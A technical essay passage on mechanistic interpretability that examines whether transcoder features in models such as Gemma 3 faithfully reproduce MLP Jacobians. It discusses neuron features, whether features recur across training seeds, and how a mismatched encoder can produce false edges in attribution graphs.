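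The denser transcoder of each pair scores higher, so the number of active features clearly matters. It isn't the only influence, because the TopK transcoder with 32 active features scores higher than the Gemma Scope one with 47, and the TopK one with 64 comes close to the Gemma Scope one with 154. Part of this difference may come from the normalisation after Gemma's MLP. The Gemma Scope transcoders predict the vector after this step, which slightly lowers the alignment they can reach. It also means that FVU values are comparable only within each pair.

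### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski built two kinds of attribution graph for the same model, one from transcoder features and one from the model's most active neurons. They found that many features in the first kind had a matching neuron in the second, which activated on similar text, promoted similar output tokens and had similar connections. They call such a feature a neuron feature.

They count neuron features using only the weights. A feature qualifies if its encoder vector is close to one of a neuron's two input directions, $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ or $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, and its decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, which is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others, including the Jacobian comparison.

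Such values are too high to arise by chance, since among 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.08 with it. In most of the 13 transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, although its boundary varies between 0.6 and 0.9 across transcoders.

Activation data support an encoder cosine threshold near 0.7. The two researchers took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation ranks a random token with the feature active above a random token without it (0.5 is chance). The median AUC was about 0.66 for features with an encoder cosine between 0.5 and 0.7, and about 0.98 for those between 0.7 and 0.85. A matching decoder is therefore not enough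 to show that a feature behaves like the neuron.

Neuron features are few but often active. In the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 22, they make up 8.9% of the dictionary and 63.8% of all activations at the 0.6 threshold. They are less common in early layers. For seven of the 13 transcoders, they account for more than half of the activations in the second half of the model at the 0.7 threshold, but for the Qwen 3 1.7B transcoder they account for only 14%.

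### Which features match the Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that at layer 22, the neuron features alone reached the same alignment as the full transcoder, about 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. Across all six Gemma Scope transcoders, the neuron features alone had almost the same alignment as the full transcoders in the later layers. The other features scored around 0.1 in nearly every layer, with an unexplained exception in the last few.

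A short calculation shows how little the other features add. If the two groups' Jacobians are perpendicular to each other, the best possible rescaling of the groups would give an alignment of

$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.304$$

Even with a score of 0.1 for the second group, this would only rise to 0.316. The other features' Jacobian must also be fairly small overall. If it were as large as the neuron features' Jacobian, adding it would have lowered the total to about 0.25.

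Part of the result follows from the definition. The MLP's Jacobian is the sum of its neurons' outer products, so a feature that copies an active neuron will normally align with at least one term of that sum. The informative finding is that the other features, as a group, barely align with the Jacobian, although they could have done so, for example by combining several neurons.

### Different seeds

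If the non-neuron features describe something in the MLP, training should find them again from different starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 that differed only in their random seed. They then counted the features that matched across each pair at the 0.7 threshold. With 64 active features, they found:

| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
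|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 262,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the middle row, 89% of neuron features recur, compared with about 3% of other features. Quadrupling the dictionary adds only 1,600 recurring features, bringing the total close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

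The results for JumpReLU transcoders are quite different. One with a dictionary of 262,000 features had 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron. The researchers acknowledge this group but don't explain it. This is a serious qualification because the Jacobian results come from Gemma Scope transcoders, which also use JumpReLU, so many of their non-neuron features may be reproducible.

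How often features recur seems to depend heavily on the training recipe, so the activation function may not be the main reason for the difference. A TopK transcoder trained with the same code as the JumpReLU one had 28,000 recurring features, about a third of the 83,000 that were active on a sample of text. The share was also about a third for the JumpReLU transcoder, but only 8% in the researchers' main TopK setup.

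A feature can recur and still have the wrong inputs. Computing the Jacobian alignment of the 54,000 recurring non-neuron features as a group would test their inputs directly. A low score would mean that training reliably finds features whose derivatives don't match the MLP's.

### Traces of the starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each trained encoder vector with its random starting value. In the main TopK setup, the median cosine similarity between the two was near zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the other features. In a typical non-neuron feature, then, almost a quarter of the encoder vector's squared length (0.48² ≈ 0.23) still lies along its random starting direction. Neuron features are active more often and so receive more training, but they found that this did not fully explain the difference.

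One would expect leftover random weights in directions that the training data barely constrains. These weights make part of the feature's attribution to upstream components random.

Again, the result did not hold for JumpReLU. In a JumpReLU transcoder trained from encoder vectors of the same starting length, most active features turned far from their initial directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Leftover initial weights may therefore explain the low alignment of non-neuron features in TopK transcoders, but they are a poor explanation for it in Gemma Scope.

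A further experiment suggests that they aren't the main problem for TopK either. The two researchers started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, with a little noise, and trained as usual with 32 active features. Alignment rose only from 0.225 to 0.238.

The claim that neuron features account for nearly all of the alignment is untested for TopK transcoders, because the study reports separate scores for neuron and non-neuron features only for Gemma Scope. With 64 active features, only about 20% of TopK activations come from neuron features at the 0.7 threshold, a much smaller share than in the denser Gemma Scope transcoder, yet the alignment of 0.276 is close to Gemma Scope's. Features that narrowly miss the threshold may explain why the scores are so close. In one baseline TopK transcoder of this width, features with a cosine above 0.5 accounted for 65% of activations.

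These counts may also help explain why Lindsey and colleagues saw alignment fall as dictionary size grew. As the TopK dictionaries grew from 32,000 to 1 million features, the neuron features' share of activations fell from 25% to 13%. If neuron features account for most of the alignment, alignment should fall too. In the JumpReLU transcoders the share stayed near 47% at every size tested, so if this explanation is right, their alignment should not fall as the dictionary grows.

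### Output error and changed predictions

Transcoders have lower output error than a small set of neurons, so their additional features must be doing something. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether it matters to the model's behaviour by measuring the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities $p$ and those of the model with replaced MLPs, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

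The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the predictions are identical.

Without training, the most active neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had reported. The two researchers then multiplied the neurons' combined output in each layer by a trained matrix, initialised as the identity. This brought the KL divergence below the transcoders', but the FVU remained substantially higher. The pattern held across the models they tested. On Gemma 3 4B, adding a linear path from the layer's input closed some of the remaining gap in FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. They conclude that some of the structure in transcoders improves reconstruction but is not relevant to the model's behaviour.

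The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the correction partly to minimise the KL divergence itself, whereas the transcoders were trained only on their own layer's output and on sparsity. The correction also adds one matrix per layer, or about 220 million trained parameters for Gemma 3 4B. Giving each transcoder the same correction and training would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons.

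The KL results and the Jacobian results also come from different substitutes. The Jacobian comparison used the uncorrected neurons, which had a high KL divergence. The correction multiplies the output by a matrix, so it also multiplies the Jacobian by that matrix, and the study doesn't report how the corrected neurons align with the MLP.

### How much of the gap comes from rank

Sparsity explains much of why the alignment is 0.3 rather than 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that matching the Jacobian of the most active neurons would bring a transcoder most of the way to the rank ceiling. If the transcoder scores 0.1 to 0.2 below those neurons at layer 22, as it usually does, they score about 0.4 to 0.5 there, and the ceiling is not far above that. An alignment of 0.3 is therefore much better than it would be if 1 were attainable.

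Rank does not explain the remaining 0.1 to 0.2, because the same limit applies to the neurons. Some of it may come from gating, which lets a neuron's derivative vary between tokens while a feature's derivative stays fixed. Even a transcoder made entirely of neuron copies would therefore lose some alignment.

To estimate the loss, suppose a neuron's gate signal is twice its second signal, and its two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The sum of the two vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the neuron's true gradient. Suppose also that half of the active neurons have derivatives three times as large as those of the other half, while all the copies have the same slope. If the neurons' outer products are perpendicular, this multiplies the alignment by another 0.89. Together, these effects would reduce a score of 0.45 to about 0.38.

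The numbers are only illustrative, and giving the copies slopes that suit each neuron's average strength would reduce the loss. Still, wrong inputs need not cause the whole gap between transcoders and neurons.

### Features that read directions the MLP hardly uses

A non-neuron feature scores near zero when moving the input along its encoder vector hardly moves the MLP's output along its decoder vector. One explanation is that the encoder reads a direction that only correlates with what the MLP uses. On ordinary text, the feature would then activate at the right times and improve the reconstruction, but tracing the output back through its encoder would identify the wrong inputs. The low FVU and low alignment of the Gemma Scope transcoders are both consistent with this explanation.

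A replacement trained on a layer's outputs can fail to recover the layer's mechanism, even without a sparsity constraint. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second gated MLP to imitate the one in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and number of neurons. It reached an FVU of 0.023, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match above 0.7 for both input and output directions. With half as many neurons in the second MLP, the figure was 28.2%. The neurons with the strongest activations were the most likely to have a match. Korznikov and colleagues also found imperfect recovery in their small sparse model. However, both experiments compare weights, and layers with different weights can still have similar Jacobians.

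### Concepts spread over several neurons

It's also possible that the non-neuron features describe real but small parts of the MLP's computation. If a group of features perfectly copies a part of the Jacobian that holds a fraction $s$ of its squared norm, and the rest of the Jacobian is perpendicular to that part, the group's alignment (its cosine with the whole Jacobian) is $\sqrt{s}$. A score of 0.05 could therefore mean a perfect copy of a part holding 0.25% of the squared norm, or a poor copy of a much larger part.

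A feature can be spread over several neurons without scoring lower. Suppose four equally strong neurons have perpendicular input and output directions, and a feature reads and writes the average of all four. While all four are active, the feature has the same alignment as a copy of any one of them. Its score falls only if some of the neurons are inactive or have weak derivatives. The low scores are therefore misleading only if the shared structure is weak compared with the strongest neurons, or if the feature is active when only part of its group is.

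The best evidence that transcoders find concepts missing from single neurons comes from bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 bigrams and, for each, picked the single feature or neuron in layers 0 to 5 that best detected it. They checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the bigram. For Gemma 3 4B, the text contained it for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons. For Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, using a transcoder whose training also required smaller parts of the dictionary to work on their own. With an ordinary TopK transcoder, the feature figure was only 2.6%, so finding bigrams depends a great deal on how the transcoder is trained.

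Groups of neurons do contain the information, since a classifier using eight neurons in the same early layers of Gemma 3 4B detected the bigrams with an AUC of about 0.98 to 0.99, almost as high as with eight transcoder features. The transcoder puts this information into one feature, which is useful to a person reading a circuit, but this doesn't show that the MLP treats the bigram as a unit, or that the feature responds to changes in its input as the MLP does. These results come from the first six layers, where neuron features are rarer than in later layers.

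In a smaller case study, the two researchers looked at how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 respond to the word, but each also responds to something else, one to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two non-neuron features whose strongest activations were all on the token "red". One feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' output directions, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron, so the feature looks like a sensible combination of neurons rather than a random leftover.

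Features in general tend to be active when related neurons are. In the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder, when a feature was active, the neuron closest to it was among the 128 most active 63% of the time, against about 1% by chance. More than 90% of the features in that dictionary are non-neuron features, so the figure probably reflects them too. However, a feature can track the MLP's activity through correlated inputs.

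Olah's argument about superposition would justify a lower score for the transcoder as a whole, but not near-zero scores for the features of genuinely shared concepts, because on this account those concepts produce the large singular values.

One could distinguish between these explanations by moving the MLP's input along a non-neuron feature's encoder vector and recording the full change in its output. If the output barely changes, the feature reads a direction that the MLP doesn't use. If the change is small but in the direction of the decoder vector, the feature captures a real effect that the overall cosine understates.

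### Interventions and other models

Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether transcoders and MLPs respond similarly to larger changes in their input, such as removing an attention head's output.

The researchers removed transcoder features from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model did addition. They selected 87 features that write to the same output directions as 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to arithmetic. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the layer's output lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 whose decoders closely matched a neuron lowered it to 75.2%. Subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider those features artifacts of incomplete training.

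That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Removing the 24 features along with the 63 caused a further drop of 45 percentage points, so the 24 seem to contribute something the model needs once the 63 are gone. In any case, the experiment tests what the features write, and a feature can write something important while reading the wrong inputs.

Cross-layer transcoders have had even less testing. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open ones, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that features writing mostly to later layers tend to be less similar to any neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. They did not compute Jacobians for these transcoders, so the inference assumes that dissimilarity to neurons indicates unfaithfulness there too.

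Shabalin and Piotrowski's Jacobian results are all for base Gemma 3 models, although their counts of neuron features also cover Qwen and Llama. The closest related evidence from another family is in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those MLPs' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports using a small set of strong neurons as a baseline, but it does not test a transcoder or its derivatives. Extending the Jacobian comparison to Qwen and Llama would take little compute, since Shabalin and Piotrowski needed less than ten hours on a single GPU for theirs, and transcoders for both families are already public.

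## Tracing a mismatch to attention, earlier layers and false circuit edges

A low Jacobian alignment shows that a transcoder and its MLP respond differently to some changes in the input, but it doesn't show which components get the wrong credit. Since the MLP's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, we can measure how strongly the MLP and the transcoder depend on each component. A similar calculation can test a single edge in an attribution graph.

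### Two ways to credit the wrong component

For example, a model should complete the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". By some late layer, one attention head might have written a vector for Copenhagen at the last position, and another head a vector for Denmark. If the MLP in this layer then adds more of the Denmark vector, it might be looking up the country from the city or amplifying the Denmark vector already there. In most text the two vectors appear together, so a transcoder can reproduce the MLP's output by reading either one.

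If the MLP looks up Denmark from the Copenhagen vector but the transcoder reads a Denmark vector already in the input, a circuit based on the transcoder will omit the lookup and show attention supplying the answer, with the MLP only strengthening it. If instead the MLP only amplifies the Denmark vector but the transcoder reads the Copenhagen vector, the circuit will show this MLP doing a lookup that attention or an earlier layer had already done.

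The two heads are hypothetical, but the conditions for both errors seem to be common. When Ameisen and colleagues traced this prompt with per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. In another of their graphs, for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, attention heads write towards the right letters and MLPs at the final position amplify the result. A possible reason they give for so much amplification is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, and each layer divides its input by the input's overall size, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. A result and the information used to compute it can therefore both remain in the residual stream for many layers.

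### Comparing the layers source by source

Write the residual stream just before the MLP as a sum of parts, $r = \sum_k p_k$, with one part for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each earlier MLP. In block 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has eight heads per attention layer, this gives 207 parts. If we hold the normalisation factor $\rho$ at its value on the token in question, the MLP's input splits in the same way:

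$$x = \sum_k x_k, \qquad x_k = \gamma \odot \frac{p_k}{\rho}$$

Gemma 3 also normalises each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so we have to hold that normalisation factor fixed too. A head's output is a sum over the earlier tokens it attends to. Dunefsky and colleagues use this to divide a head's contribution among those tokens, which lets us measure how much a particular head contributes by attending to a particular token.

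For each part, we then compute $J_{\text{MLP}}\,x_k$ and $J_{\text{TC}}\,x_k$, which estimate the part's contribution to the output of the MLP and of the transcoder. We can compare the directions and lengths of these two vectors. To get a single number for each part, we choose an output direction $v$, such as the one that promotes the token "Denmark", and compute the credit $v^{\top}J\,x_k$ for each Jacobian $J$.

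Over all parts, the credits sum to $v^{\top}J\,x$, which is about twice as large for a gated MLP as for a transcoder without biases. A transcoder that gave every part the right share would therefore still appear about half as sensitive to each of them. Dividing each layer's credits by their total removes this difference. When large positive and negative credits nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the division becomes unstable, so it is better to report the credits themselves.

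The next step is to remove each part and run both layers again:

$$\Delta_k = f(x) - f(x - x_k)$$

with $f$ standing first for the MLP and then for the transcoder. We remove the part from the input of this layer alone and leave the rest of the model as it was. Switching off the head everywhere would also change the later heads and MLPs that read its output, and we could no longer tell how much of the difference came from this layer.

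Removal shows effects that the derivatives miss, such as features crossing their thresholds. If the credits agree but the removals don't, the transcoder probably matches the MLP for small changes but not for large ones. If both disagree in the same way, the transcoder depends on the wrong inputs. But removing a part completely can be an unnatural change, because some components write a large constant vector on every token. Replacing the part with its average over many tokens, or with its value on a different prompt, tests only the information specific to this prompt.

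In the Copenhagen example, suppose we remove the Denmark vector. If the MLP looks up the country but the transcoder reads it from that vector, the MLP's output should hardly change and the transcoder's should drop. If the MLP amplifies the vector but the transcoder looks up the country, the MLP's output should drop and the transcoder's should hardly change.

### An example with two directions

Consider an MLP that reads only direction 1 of its input and has a single output, $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$. On some tokens an earlier layer writes 1 along direction 1, and on exactly those tokens attention writes 1 along direction 2. The only inputs that ever occur are therefore (1, 1) and (0, 0). A transcoder with one feature and no bias matches the MLP on both whenever the two entries of its encoder vector add up to 1:

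| Encoder | Jacobian alignment | Credit to the earlier layer | Credit to attention | Output without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), same as the MLP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.89 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

All four encoders have an FVU of zero. The encoder (0.5, 0.5) is the shortest, so a penalty on the size of the weights would favour it. It attributes half of the output to attention and predicts that removing attention would halve the output, but the output doesn't depend on attention. Sparsity can't explain the alignment of 0.71, because the MLP's Jacobian has rank 1 and a single feature could match it perfectly.

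The encoder (2, −1) has a higher alignment than (0.5, 0.5), but its prediction for removing attention is off by 1 instead of 0.5. So even when the alignment is fairly high, we still need to check the prediction for the component we care about.

In the example, the MLP computes its output from the earlier layer's signal, but the transcoder partly reads what attention wrote and so misattributes part of the output to attention. If the MLP read only direction 2, the opposite would happen, and the encoder (0.5, 0.5) would attribute half of attention's contribution to the earlier layer.

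### How the encoder sets every incoming edge

In a graph built from per-layer transcoders, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} M_{st}\, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $M_{st}$ carries a vector from the source's layer and position to the input of the target's MLP. It adds up all the routes through attention heads and along the residual stream, with attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen, and leaves out routes through other MLPs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same three factors to trace a model that handles images and text. For two features on the same token, the route straight along the residual stream contributes $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$, apart from the normalisation, which is the form that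 Dunefsky and colleagues derived.

The vector $\delta_s = a_s M_{st}\,d_s$ is the source's contribution to the MLP's input, and the edge is the dot product of this vector with the encoder, $e_t\cdot\delta_s$. These contributions are the same for every feature that reads this input, so a feature's encoder alone determines how its credit is divided among the sources.

The contributions, including those from embeddings and error nodes, add up to the MLP's input $x$ apart from constant bias terms. Leaving those aside, we have

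$$\sum_s A_{s\to t} = e_t \cdot \sum_s \delta_s = e_t \cdot x$$

which is the feature's activation before its own bias and threshold. Error nodes make this exact, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, by supplying whatever output the transcoders missed. They do not flag wrong inputs.

The sum is correct for any encoder, so it can't be used to check whether the individual edges are correct. Suppose we add a vector $n$ perpendicular to $x$ to $e_t$. The activation on this token stays the same, but the edge from each source changes by $n\cdot\delta_s$, and these changes cancel in the total. In the two-direction example, adding $n = (-0.5, 0.5)$ turns the correct encoder into the one that gives attention half the credit. The training loss on other tokens constrains $n$, but only to the extent that the data varies along $n$.

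Edges into a feature may be less reliable than edges out of it, which depend on its decoder vector. One hint is that when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, many of the original neurons had a partner with an almost identical output direction but a less closely matched input direction. This seems natural for a layer trained on its outputs, because a wrong input direction may cause no error, while a wrong output direction causes one whenever the neuron is active.

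### Errors along a path

A circuit usually runs through several layers, and errors in credit multiply along the way. Ameisen and colleagues measure a node's influence by taking the absolute values of the edges, scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, multiplying them along each path and adding up the paths. If three successive layers each give the true source only half of its credit, the true path keeps

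$$0.5^3 = 0.125$$

of the influence it should have, and the other 87.5% goes elsewhere. Over seven layers, as in the chain of Copenhagen features, the same error would leave less than 1%.

Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. A true path with an eighth of its proper influence could look like a minor branch or be pruned.

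The error may matter less if the wrongly credited component got its information from the same place as the true one. If an attention head and an earlier MLP both read the feature for "Copenhagen", the misdirected credit will return to that feature one step further back. The graph would then connect the right words in the prompt to the answer, but by the wrong route. It would still be useful for tasks such as finding which words mattered, but not for deciding which layer to edit.

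### Testing one edge

Suppose a graph contains a path from a source $s$ through a feature $t$ to a later node $u$, and we want to test the layer that contains $t$. The real MLP has no feature $t$, so the weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$ has no direct counterpart in it. However, we can compare how much of the source's effect on $u$ passes through the layer. Let $v$ be the direction in the layer's output that $u$ reads, which we get by carrying the encoder vector of $u$ back through the frozen attention and normalisation. The two quantities are

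$$v^{\top}J_{\text{TC}}\,\delta_s = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} A_{s\to f}\,(d_f\cdot v), \qquad v^{\top}J_{\text{MLP}}\,\delta_s$$

The sum includes every active feature in the layer because several of them may pass the source's effect on to $u$. If $t$ supplies most of the sum and the two quantities disagree, the edge from $s$ to $t$ misrepresents how this layer connects $s$ to $u$. If many features contribute, the test shows only that they are wrong as a group.

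A single backward pass through the MLP tests all the sources at once. It gives the vector $J_{\text{MLP}}^{\top}v$, whose dot product with each $\delta_s$ is the credit that source should get. This vector acts as an encoder for $u$, but it is computed from the real MLP. The transcoder's equivalent is $\sum_f (d_f\cdot v)\,e_f$. In the two-direction example, the real vector is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0.5, 0.5), so the edge from attention should be 0 instead of 0.5, and the edge from the earlier layer should be 1.

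As in the source-by-source comparison, we should divide the credits by their totals before comparing a gated MLP with a transcoder. In Gemma 3, $v$ applies to the output after the second normalisation, so the MLP's Jacobian has to include that normalisation, with its scale held fixed. It is also worth subtracting $\delta_s$ from the layer's input and rerunning both layers, since the source's contribution may be large.

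Graphs that use the model's own neurons as nodes don't have learned encoders. *ADAG* (2026) computes the edge between two MLP neurons by attributing the later neuron's activation to the earlier one, while blocking gradients through the MLPs in between. This edge depends on the neuron's real weights and on the rule for dividing credit between the gate and the second signal, but not on directions learned in a separate training run.

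*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a design that falls between the two. Its features represent only the difference between a base model and a version trained for reasoning, and the edges between them pass through the base model's own MLPs, so the computation the two models share keeps its real input dependence. The last step into each feature still goes through a trained encoder, so a feature's activation could still be attributed to the wrong source, but the error would be confined to what the additional training changed.

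### Feature-to-feature tests in the 2025 circuit-tracing paper

To test their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn from the original model on 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it. Relatively few pairs had a strong influence in the graph and no measured effect, or the reverse. This is good evidence that the graphs pick out connections that matter, but a ranking of absolute changes does not test whether the predicted effects have the right size or sign.

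The test can also miss wrong encoders, because researchers measure a feature's activation in the original model by applying the feature's own encoder to the model's activations. Suppose an earlier feature causes attention to write along direction 2 in the two-direction example. Removing that earlier feature changes the MLP's input from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the activation of the feature with encoder (0.5, 0.5) falls from 1 to 0.5, the amount its edge predicts. But the MLP's output stays at 1, so the experiment would confirm an edge that is false for the MLP.

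Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct interactions between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention patterns stay fixed, and that the real test is whether the knock-on effects are right. In the example, the graph predicts that a third feature, which reads the MLP's output, would change, but in the original model it would not. A correlation over all pairs of features mixes informative cases like this one with direct effects that were unlikely to fail the test.

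When the experiments change a feature, they also fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which prevents knock-on effects within that range. In the correlation test, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so only MLPs after those layers could reveal an error by responding differently from their transcoders.

Some of the case studies test knock-on effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features on the last-digit path weakened and those on the other path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This result depends on how the real later layers responded, so it supports the division into two paths, but it doesn't show that each edge within a path is attributed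 to the right component.

The researchers call this kind of validation very coarse. They usually changed several related features at once, checked mainly the direction of the effects and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so they had to use negative multiples of the original values. They suspect this is because their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely. Zeroing a feature could also fail because its effect was overestimated, but backup mechanisms or parts of the computation that the transcoder missed could have the same result.

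### Perturbations of the whole replacement model

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns in both the original and the replacement model and changed the residual stream at one token in each. They added a feature's encoder vector, added a random direction, or altered an upstream feature.

One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, even the best choice of scale would leave an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the initial error is in the direction of the response. Over several layers, the direction became gradually worse, while errors in size could become catastrophic. The researchers suspect that the size errors occur because the replacement model freezes its normalisation factors and the original does not.

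How much a cosine of 0.8 says about a single layer depends on what one compares. If it is the residual stream, both models carry the original perturbation forward unchanged, which makes them look more alike. Suppose the perturbation has length 1, and the MLP and its transcoder each add a response of length 0.5, with the three vectors all perpendicular. The two responses then have nothing in common, but the changes in the residual stream have a cosine of

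$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

and the normalised squared error is 0.4. Real responses are unlikely to be completely unrelated, but subtracting the perturbation before comparing would give a much more informative score.

Even then, a test several layers later would not separate wrong inputs from other causes of disagreement. Features switch on or off as the perturbation grows. The replacement model holds its error terms constant, but the part of the real MLP's output that they represent may change. Each transcoder along the way makes its own errors and receives an input already altered by earlier ones. This study also used cross-layer transcoders, which can skip steps that the model carries out in sequence, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model.

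Skipping steps can't be the whole explanation, because per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change, but then grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. The largest cross-layer dictionaries also seemed slightly less faithful than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. This could be because larger dictionaries have more features with the wrong inputs, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the other causes.

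### Neuron features in attribution graphs

Since neuron features account for almost all of the Jacobian alignment in Gemma 3's later layers, it matters how many of a circuit's nodes are neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski generated up to 200 attribution graphs for each of nine transcoders, using short prompts that the model completed correctly. They then kept the most influential features at each token and counted the neuron features among them, with a cosine threshold of 0.6. The table shows the percentages for four of the models in the early, middle and late thirds of their layers:

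| Model | Top 100 per token: early, middle, late | Top 10 per token: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25, 39, 60 | 13, 24, 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22, 41, 70 | 11, 26, 77 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 29, 64, 59 | 14, 61, 47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10, 12, 39 | 13, 20, 38 |

In Gemma, neuron features make up most of the late-layer nodes but only a minority of the early-layer nodes, and their share of the early layers falls as the pruning becomes stricter. Suppose a path in Gemma 3 4B passes through one feature in each third of the model and the three are independent. The chance that all three are neuron features is about 6% with the top 100 features per token and about 2% with the top 10. Real paths are not random selections, but most of them probably include at least one feature of the kind that barely matched the MLP's Jacobian.

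Most of these paths may be correct, and a feature that matches a neuron can still have wrong edges. An encoder vector with a cosine of 0.6 to a neuron's input direction has only 36% of its squared length along that direction, and the rest may respond to the outputs of other components. The shares show which parts of a graph most need testing, mainly the early layers.

### The arithmetic, line-break and distress circuits

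The addition experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is the study's clearest causal result. Removing the 28 arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, and removing the 87 transcoder features left it at 30.6%. The drops are similar, so the features write much of what those neurons write, but neither removal tests what the features read.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared activations across addition problems with both numbers running from 1 to 99. For the 63 features whose decoders closely matched a neuron, the activations had an average correlation of 0.78 with the neuron's. This is closer to a test of input dependence because the numbers in the prompt vary, but changing them alters the embeddings, the attention outputs and the earlier MLP outputs all at once. If attention and an earlier layer both carry the last digit, a feature will have the same activation pattern whichever of them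 it depends on.

Two units can respond to the same property without reading the same direction, so similar activity is weak evidence that they read from the same components. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active at particular character positions in a line and help the model predict where the line will end. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters. Of the eight clearest features in layer 20, seven followed the response curve of a single matching neuron, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.98. For the eighth, 462 neurons had a response curve with a correlation above 0.7, but none had a similar encoder direction.

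The same study includes a circuit built from neurons instead of transcoder features. The two researchers gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B impossible number puzzles and repeatedly rejected its answers, which led to responses that expressed distress. They derived a steering vector for this behaviour, traced its direct effects on later neurons and used a language model to narrow the candidates to 41. Multiplying these neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 from 66% to 31%, without affecting results on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness. The circuit's incoming edges come from the neurons' real weights, so there is no encoder to mislead. But this intervention, too, changed what the neurons write and didn't test what they respond to.

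No published experiment appears to isolate input misattribution in a published circuit. The Jacobian comparisons cover single layers and don't trace the effects through a particular graph, while the circuit experiments either change outputs or combine the effects of many layers. It is unknown, then, how many edges in existing graphs are wrong for this reason. An experiment could take the strongest edges into each MLP layer in a public graph for Gemma 3 and remove each source's contribution only from that layer's input. It could then compare the change in the MLP's output with the change the transcoder predicts. The model and its transcoders are public, and each test takes little computation.

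### Do wrong edges matter if the predictions are right?

One view is that a wrong edge matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, researchers can use either of two circuits that always make the same predictions. The opposing view is that a circuit should describe how the model reaches its answers, so a circuit that shows the wrong method is false even if its answers always match the model's.

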